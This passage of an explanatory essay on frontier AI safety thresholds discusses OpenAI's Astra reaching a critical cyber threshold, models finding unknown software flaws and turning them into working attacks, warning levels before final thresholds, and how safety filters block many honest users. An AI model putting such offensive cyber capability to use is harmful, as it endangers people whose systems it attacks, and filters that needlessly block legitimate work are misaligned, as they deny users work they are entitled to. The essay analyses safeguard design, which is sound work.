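The clearest case is Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company could not rule out that the unfinished model had reached its Critical cyber threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

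On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor on it. Experts then watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

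In this case the precaution brought protection forward by 25 days. One case isn't enough to estimate how often such alarms are false. The biological classifications are even less informative, because a company that can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold can't later discover that its alarm was false.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is also a very easy standard to meet. Ten failures can't rule out a 31% completion rate, so a company with little data could never relax its safeguards. In practice, the companies seem to act when the evidence makes a serious capability reasonably likely, but they don't say how likely it must be.

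### One line or several warning levels

A single threshold near the end of a long chain of steps can bias findings towards "not crossed". An assessor needs evidence about almost every step to conclude that a system has crossed the threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't if just one step is missing or doubtful. The missing evidence is harder to get because no company can ethically test whether its system would help someone carry out a complete biological attack.

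Suppose an attack takes six steps, and the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the system gives enough help with each one. If these judgements are independent, the chance that it gives enough help with all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The better guess is therefore that the system has not crossed the threshold, but it would be a mistake to treat the 26% chance as zero when deciding on safeguards. An assessor who reported the 26% and multiplied it by the harm would need no extra thresholds.

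Nobody has reliable probabilities of this kind for biology, so warning levels before the final threshold could be a practical substitute. A developer would commit in advance to specific safeguards once a system improved people's results at a hard step by a certain amount, or once novices needed much less correction from an expert. These levels could be based on measurements a company can make, and they would leave it less room to reinterpret the results afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold but added protections anyway. With warning levels, it would have added them because of an earlier commitment.

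Anterola and colleagues propose something similar for cyberattacks, with three levels: helping with multi-step operations, independently finding software flaws, and independently attacking well-defended targets. They cite a system that has already found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which would meet the middle level but not the highest.

The simulated network attack shows how an earlier warning might have worked. Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026, but neither finished the attack. In April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps and sometimes finished it. A warning level set at 16 steps would have given two months' notice, although the right level is easy to choose in hindsight.

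Partial progress was a more ambiguous signal in Hong and colleagues' trial. A larger share of people with language models reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, but no more of them completed the core tasks. A warning level based on those stages might have provided early evidence of a real benefit, but it might also have been triggered by progress that makes little difference to the final outcome. Warning levels should therefore focus on the hardest steps.

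The break-even rule gives another reason to have several levels, because safeguards differ in cost and so become worthwhile at different values of p. The benefits and costs in this table are invented.

| Safeguard | Benefit divided by cost, if there is no threshold | Worth adopting when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of use | 20 | 0.95 |
| Filters on answers | 3 | 0.67 |
| Access for vetted customers only | 1.2 | 0.17 |

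As capability increases and p falls, a developer should add monitoring first and restrict access last. With a single threshold at p = 0.67 for all three measures, the developer would add monitoring too late and restrict access too early.

More levels also mean more false alarms. If a harmless system has an independent 10% chance of setting off each of three levels, it has a 27% chance of setting off at least one. Anthropic acknowledges that its filters will sometimes block legitimate questions and that running them takes extra computing power. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some honest work, including defensive cybersecurity work. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that some scientists fear tighter limits on biology could hold back new drugs.

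Even when a filter is very accurate, most of the people it blocks are honest, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million honest conversations about biology a month and ten with people planning an attack. A filter that blocks 0.1% of the honest conversations and 90% of the dangerous ones stops 10,000 honest conversations and nine dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if an honest user loses a few minutes, but not if a laboratory loses months of work. Anthropic reduces the disruption by exempting vetted organisations from some of the filters.

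These drawbacks are a reason to attach light, reversible safeguards to the early levels and keep long delays and severe limits on access for stronger evidence. Each level also needs a rule for removing its safeguards. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return Claude Opus 4 to ordinary protections, but a precaution meant to be temporary may never end if nobody can show that a model is below the threshold.
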